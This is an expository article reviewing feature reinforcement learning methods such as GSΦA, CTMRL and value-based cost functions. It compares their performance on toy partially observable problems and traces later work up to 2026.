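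GSΦA could also have learned the majority rule from its data. An agent that acts at random opens a door two times out of three, so it seldom listens several times in a row. In 5,000 random actions, it can expect to open a door after exactly three reports about 82 times. The first two reports disagree in about 21 of these cases, and in about ten of those the agent opens the door favoured by the majority of the reports. There is roughly a one in five chance that none of those ten openings reveals the tiger, which would make the rule look perfect. Q-learning could later correct the value of opening a door, but not the choice of states.

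### Time and memory

The clearest advantage of GSΦA is its speed. Nguyen and colleagues report that it finished in minutes while MC-AIXI-CTW needed hours, though they give no exact times. Earlier measurements by Veness and colleagues make this plausible. On Tiger, MC-AIXI-CTW needed 10.6 seconds of search per step for near-optimal play, or almost 15 hours for one 5,000-step evaluation. The same evaluation on the 4×4 Grid, at 0.3 seconds per step, would take 25 minutes. GSΦA avoids this search time because it doesn't plan afresh at each step.

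MC-AIXI-CTW also adds nodes to its trees when new contexts appear, so its memory use can grow in proportion to time. GSΦA's Q-table for Tiger has 39 × 3 = 117 entries and stays that size. The agent's stored history also grows with time, but recording a step takes much less memory than the tree nodes a step can create.

Nguyen and colleagues concede that MC-AIXI-CTW is "more principled". If some tree within the depth limit predicts the environment well, its mixture of trees comes to predict well too, and with enough simulations its planner approaches the best action under that mixture. GSΦA has no comparable guarantee. In practice, MC-AIXI-CTW also relies on a heuristic. Planning far enough ahead to decide when exploring is worthwhile would take too much computation, so Veness and colleagues made the agent take random actions at a gradually falling rate.

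### Limits of the experiments

The comparison doesn't isolate the reason for GSΦA's lead over U-Tree. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it mainly to their global cost function, but the agents also differ in how they explore, search for trees and estimate values. Testing this explanation would require changing only the splitting criterion. U-Tree is also hard to reproduce fairly. Veness and colleagues found no public reference program, so they wrote their own, choosing its tests and limiting its memory to five steps. They tuned its learning and exploration rates for each problem, but it still took up to two days to run 50,000 steps. Its results also vary between problems. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), a baseline with U-Tree's splitting rule did well on two of four problems and poorly on the other two.

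Nguyen and colleagues omitted error bars because they thought the overall conclusions were clear. Omitting them is reasonable when a rival agent loses money or never finds the optimum, but it leaves the close results uncertain, such as the marginal gap in the Cheese Maze after 5,000 steps. They also give only one tree size per problem, although GSΦA's search is random and could return a different tree in each of the ten runs.

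The scores exclude the reward the agents lost while exploring. Random play in Tiger loses about 30 per step, so GSΦA loses about 150,000 over its first 5,000 actions, which are random. Even with the best policy, it would need about 140,000 more steps to recover that loss. MC-AIXI-CTW had similar losses in 2010, when its exploration schedule for Tiger implied about 9,900 random actions in total. The tests therefore compare the policies the agents had learned by each checkpoint, not their total reward, which a reinforcement learning agent is supposed to maximise.

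All four problems come from the suite of nine on which Veness and colleagues had tested MC-AIXI-CTW, GSΦA's strongest rival. That choice could favor MC-AIXI-CTW, but both agents suit problems that need only a short memory, and Nguyen and colleagues limit their claim to such problems. They left out the two problems with the most possible observations, tic-tac-toe with 19,683 and a partially observable Pac-Man with 65,536. GSΦA adds a branch for every possible observation when it splits a node on observations, so its first split in tic-tac-toe would create 19,683 states, nearly four for each of its 5,000 random actions. U-Tree and MC-AIXI-CTW can avoid this by splitting on single bits.

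The four problems are also easy to explore at random. Episodes are short, and 5,000 random actions produce plenty of rewards to learn from. If a reward instead required 20 correct moves in a row, with four actions to choose from each time, a random agent would succeed about once in 10¹² attempts. GSΦA's initial history would almost certainly contain no reward, and the best-scoring map would have a single state. Without a second map search, the agent would keep that map even if it later found the reward.

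## Where did the method stop working, and what replaced it?

Within a year of the Athens workshop, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter gave up the random search. In *Context Tree Maximizing* (2012), they concede that the search doesn't guarantee the best tree, "or even a good one, given limited search time", and suspect that this is why the approach struggled in large domains. In other work, the group went on to question the cost function, the use of context trees, and finally the idea that the states must form an MDP.

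### Computing the best tree

The replacement, CTMRL (context tree maximizing for reinforcement learning), finds its tree exactly. It adapts a close relative of context tree weighting, the method by which MC-AIXI-CTW averages over trees. Where weighting averages the probabilities with and without a split at each node, context tree maximizing keeps only the larger:

P(node) = ½ max{ P(bits seen here, without a split), P(left child) P(right child) }

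The algorithm starts at the deepest nodes, which cannot be split further, and works upwards, recording the better option at each node. It then follows these options from the root down to build the best tree.

Suppose that eight zeros and eight ones follow a certain context. Coding them without a split takes about 18.3 bits with the estimator that MC-AIXI-CTW uses. If the symbol one step further back separates the zeros from the ones perfectly, the two groups take 4.7 bits together, so splitting gives the shorter code. If each group still holds four zeros and four ones, the two groups take 19.7 bits together, and the node stays a leaf.

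This shortcut works because the code length is a sum over leaves, so the best subtree below one child doesn't depend on the subtree below the other. GSΦA's cost lacks this property because splitting a leaf creates new states, which changes the transition counts of every state that leads to that leaf. According to Nguyen's thesis, the time the new method needs to find the best tree grows only linearly.

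CTMRL then learns by Q-learning, as GSΦA does, so it doesn't have to plan again at each step. Nguyen and colleagues found that on six domains its policies were as good as MC-AIXI-CTW's, and that it took an order of magnitude less time. The six included Pocman, a partially observable version of Pac-Man that the 2011 paper left out.

*Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) describes the compromises that Pocman required. The trees took up so much memory that CTMRL discarded them at the start of every learning loop and built new ones from the previous loop's history alone. This wasted so much data that CTMRL needed 100 million steps. That is practical in a simulated game, but a robot taking ten actions a second would need almost four months.

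### Predicting states or predicting value

Even an exact search can choose a poor map if the cost it minimises favours one. Hutter's cost has no term for observations, and he expected this to let the agent ignore irrelevant detail. Daswani and colleagues replied that this advantage disappears when the maps are context trees, which they call suffix trees. Any tree larger than a bare root branches first on the latest observation, so the sequence of states determines the sequence of observations, and a code for the states also encodes the observations. If a light in the background blinks in a pattern five steps long, a longer memory helps to predict the light and shortens the code, even if the light is irrelevant to reward.

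They proposed scoring a map by how well it supports Q-learning:

Cost_QL(Φ) = min_Q ½ Σₜ Δₜ² + (β/2) |S| |A| log n

Δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Δₜ is the gap that a Q-learning update partly closes. For the robot that cannot tell two junctions apart, suppose that turning left ends the task with a reward of 10 in one corridor and −10 in the other. If the two are equally common, the best value for a single table entry is 0, so every left turn adds ½ × 10² = 50 to the cost. Separate states remove this error, and after 1,000 steps, with two actions and β = 1, the extra state adds only about 10 to the cost. Predicting the blinking light would not reduce the error.

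When outcomes are random, some error remains even with a perfect map. In the long run, the average of Δ² is the mean squared gap between each Q-value and its expected target, plus the mean variance of the target r + γ max Q. That variance also depends on Q, so the Q-values that minimise the formula need not be the true ones. In practice, the program runs Q-learning over the stored history, then computes the cost from the resulting table.

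Daswani and colleagues tested two versions: hQL, which uses context trees, and FAhQL, which estimates values as a weighted sum of features. Each feature checks whether a particular observation occurred a certain number of steps ago, and FAhQL can add one without splitting a whole state. They ran both agents and ΦMDP 30 times on Tiger and the Cheese Maze. Each run began with only 200 random actions, and the agent could change its map after every 100 steps. All three agents searched by simulated annealing, so this comparison isolates the effect of the cost function better than the 2011 comparison with U-Tree. However, Daswani and colleagues published settings only for the two new agents, and they tuned those settings mildly for each problem.

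On Tiger the three agents performed similarly. Both hQL and ΦMDP settled on seven states, whereas GSΦA had used 39 in 2011. One state records that the agent has just opened a door, and the other six combine the latest report with whatever came before it. These states are enough for the policy that Daswani and colleagues call optimal, which is to wait until the last two reports agree. Taken literally, that policy opens a door after the reports left, right, right, and earns about 0.67 per step. Waiting until one side leads by two would earn about 1.08, so these seven states are not enough for the best play.

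The agents differed more clearly on the Cheese Maze, where hQL converged fastest, using 16 states at best, and ΦMDP converged only in the last few of 100 rounds. FAhQL generally needed 36 weights, while hQL needed 64 table entries. The agents' rewards sometimes fell suddenly after a change of map, because an agent with new states hasn't yet learned how to act in them.

On Pocman, an observation consists of 16 bits that describe nearby walls, food and ghosts. GSΦA's trees could not cope with so many possible observations. FAhQL could, because each of its features tests a single bit from one of the last four observations. Daswani and colleagues compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, the best agent on this problem at the time:

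| Agent | Processor cores | Memory | Time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 96 bits of context | 8 | 32 GB | 60 hours | 100,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 48 bits of context | 8 | 14.5 GB | 49.5 hours | 350,000 |
| FAhQL | 1 | 0.4 GB | 17.5 hours | 350,000 |

The 96-bit version of MC-AIXI-CTW ran out of memory, so the comparison of rewards uses the 48-bit version, which has a memory of two observations and plans two steps ahead. Its rewards were comparable to FAhQL's. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter wrote in their 2014 review that FAhQL "outperformed" MC-AIXI-CTW, but the 2013 experiment was a single run against this smaller version and shows only that the rewards were comparable. FAhQL's savings in memory and time are large enough to be convincing despite these limits. FAhQL also used far less experience than CTMRL, which used 100 million steps.

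The 2014 review also gives reasons to keep a model. An agent that has learned how its environment works can evaluate policies it has never followed, and it may need less data to do so. A value-based cost discards that information but is easier to scale up. The review suggests combining the two by building a model and judging it by the values it yields, though nobody in the group had tried this by 2014. Nguyen's thesis also reports problems with the original cost functions, found by testing and analysing them on toy examples.

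### Remembering further back

Context trees also handle long delays badly. In the T-Maze, the agent sees a signal at the start, walks down a uniform corridor, and must turn left or right at the end according to the signal. If the corridor is 50 steps long, the tree must reach back more than 50 steps. A search that grows the tree gradually has nothing to guide it, because extending the tree by one or two steps brings no benefit until it reaches the signal.

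In *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees* (2012), Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter allowed branches of the tree to loop back to an earlier node. An agent reading its history backwards can then follow the same loop for every corridor observation until it reaches the signal. Four states are enough for a corridor of any length, because they only have to record which of the two signals appeared and whether the agent has reached the junction. Daswani's doctoral thesis, *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, reports the best results then known on the T-Maze and good results on larger problems that need long memory.

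Tiger has a subtler version of the same difficulty. To wait until one side leads by two, the agent must keep track of the lead. After a long alternation of left and right, two final reports of "right" may leave right ahead by one or by two, depending on how the sequence began. No context tree of limited depth can always distinguish these cases, although a machine with five states, one for each lead from −2 to 2, could.

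### States that need not be Markov

The original framework looks for states that form an MDP. Hutter's *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) proves that the states don't need to form an MDP, as long as all histories assigned to the same state have nearly the same optimal action-values.

Suppose turning left is worth 5 and turning right 3 in each of two situations. Turning left leads to a red room from the first situation and a blue room from the second. The best action differs between the rooms, but the rooms are worth the same. If the agent merges the two situations, the result isn't an MDP, because the probability of finding a red room depends on the history. But the agent can treat it as an MDP by averaging the transition probabilities. Turning left is worth 5 in both situations, so it is worth 5 under any weighted average of them, and the solution of this artificial MDP is still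 optimal in the real environment.

The theorem also limits how many states any problem requires. An agent could round each action's optimal value to one of, say, 100 levels and group histories whose rounded values match. With three actions, this gives at most 100³, or one million, states, however complicated the environment is. Higher accuracy or a longer horizon requires more levels. The theorem proves that a small map exists but doesn't show how to find it, because grouping the histories requires knowing their optimal values, which the agent is trying to learn.

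The result favours value-based costs over Hutter's original cost, which penalises the merged state because the colour of the next room is unpredictable. Cost_QL does not penalise it, because both rooms have the same value.

### Atari and the limits of exploration

By 2014, several agents did so well on the small test problems that their results no longer showed which was better. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter turned to the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. They planned to have an agent learn by imitating a planning program with access to the game's simulator. The program would play, sometimes making poor moves deliberately, and estimate the return from each action. The agent would then look for features that reproduced those estimates. Their first models fitted the training data well, but they cautioned that this did not guarantee good play.

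Daswani's thesis explains that an agent in a very large environment needs a good representation to explore systematically, but must explore systematically to find one. Daswani avoided this circularity by giving the agent an oracle that supplies the value of any action in any state during training. The agent learned to approximate these values with a weighted sum of features, and Daswani tested it on Atari games. This brought feature learning to a large domain, but the agent no longer had to work out the values from rewards, which is the hardest part of reinforcement learning. The thesis names two remaining obstacles, the random search for a map and the need to store the whole uncompressed history. CTMRL had removed the random search, but only for context trees.

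Nguyen's thesis approached exploration through theory. It studies how much reward an agent loses while finding out which of a set of candidate maps to use, compared with an agent that already knows the environment's states, dynamics and best policy. The 2010 consistency theorem did not quantify this loss, called regret. An existing algorithm, BLB, had a regret of order T^(2/3) after T steps, plus a term that could be exponentially large. Nguyen's IBLB removes the large term and can handle infinitely many candidates. Three further algorithms achieve the optimal order, T^(1/2). Halving the average loss per step takes eight times as many steps when regret grows as T^(2/3), and four times as many when it grows as T^(1/2).

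### The criterion after 2020

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, by Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, makes the clearest later use of ΦMDP. Its agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, starts with a large stock of yes-or-no questions about the history, called predicates. The answers to a set of predicates make up the state, so each set defines a feature map. To score the maps, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng dropped the state term from Hutter's cost function and kept the code length of the rewards and the complexity penalty. They argue that the state term is independent of reward and serves only to make the resulting MDP easier to learn.

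Dropping it also has a risk. If a light shows which of two paths leads to a prize several steps away, the agent needs to remember the light when it chooses a path. But that choice brings no immediate reward, so remembering the light at that point doesn't shorten the reward code. Cost_QL would count the benefit of remembering, because it includes the value of the next state.

The agent first selects predicates that help identify situations in which a particular reward is unusually likely, rather than minimising even the reduced cost directly. It then averages over context trees built on those predicates and plans by simulation, like MC-AIXI-CTW. Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested it on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people, based on email contacts. At each step the agent saw incomplete test results and could quarantine people, vaccinate them or do nothing. It started with 1,489 predicates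 about things such as infection rates and its own recent actions.

The agent learned to end the epidemic, while U-Tree and another tree-based method did not improve. With a weak vaccine it quarantined almost constantly, and with a strong one it mostly vaccinated and quarantined at well-chosen moments. But it never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice was useless. The selected predicates mostly described current infection rates, so the agent sometimes could not distinguish a population with two doses from one with none, which is perceptual aliasing again. People also had to write the predicates, which is some of the design work that Hutter had wanted to automate. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still presents ΦMDP as a way to rank candidate maps, and suggests logic or deep learning as a source of candidates.

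Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use no map but share hQL's value-based approach. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its total reward over a fixed number of future steps and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They proved that AIQI eventually comes as close to optimal as desired if its hypotheses include the true distribution of its future rewards. This condition is demanding because those rewards depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on its predictions.

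A computable version, AIQI-CTW, predicts with context tree weighting. Kim and Lee tested it against MC-AIXI-CTW on the 4×4 Grid, Kuhn Poker and a biased form of rock-paper-scissors. To limit the running time, they stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 steps but ran AIQI-CTW for 100,000. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which agent learns more from the same experience, but it shows that planning by simulation was still slow in 2026, even on these toy problems.

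Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI has a weakness that bears on the older argument about models. Suppose an agent inherits a long record of someone else's play. Completing a sequence of correct moves gives a reward of 1, but the previous player completed it in only 10% of attempts. A safe alternative gives 0.2. AIQI learns that starting the sequence is worth 0.1, so it keeps avoiding it except in rare random tries. An agent with a model could work out from the same record that completing the sequence gives 1.

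Many agents for partially observed tasks now learn what to remember by training a neural network. The agent in *Decoupled Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction for Discrete Grids* (2025), for example, feeds a window of recent observations and actions into an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step as a list of numbers. Training shapes those numbers to behave like the states of an MDP, which was also Hutter's aim. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, so it doesn't need to search through a list of separate maps.
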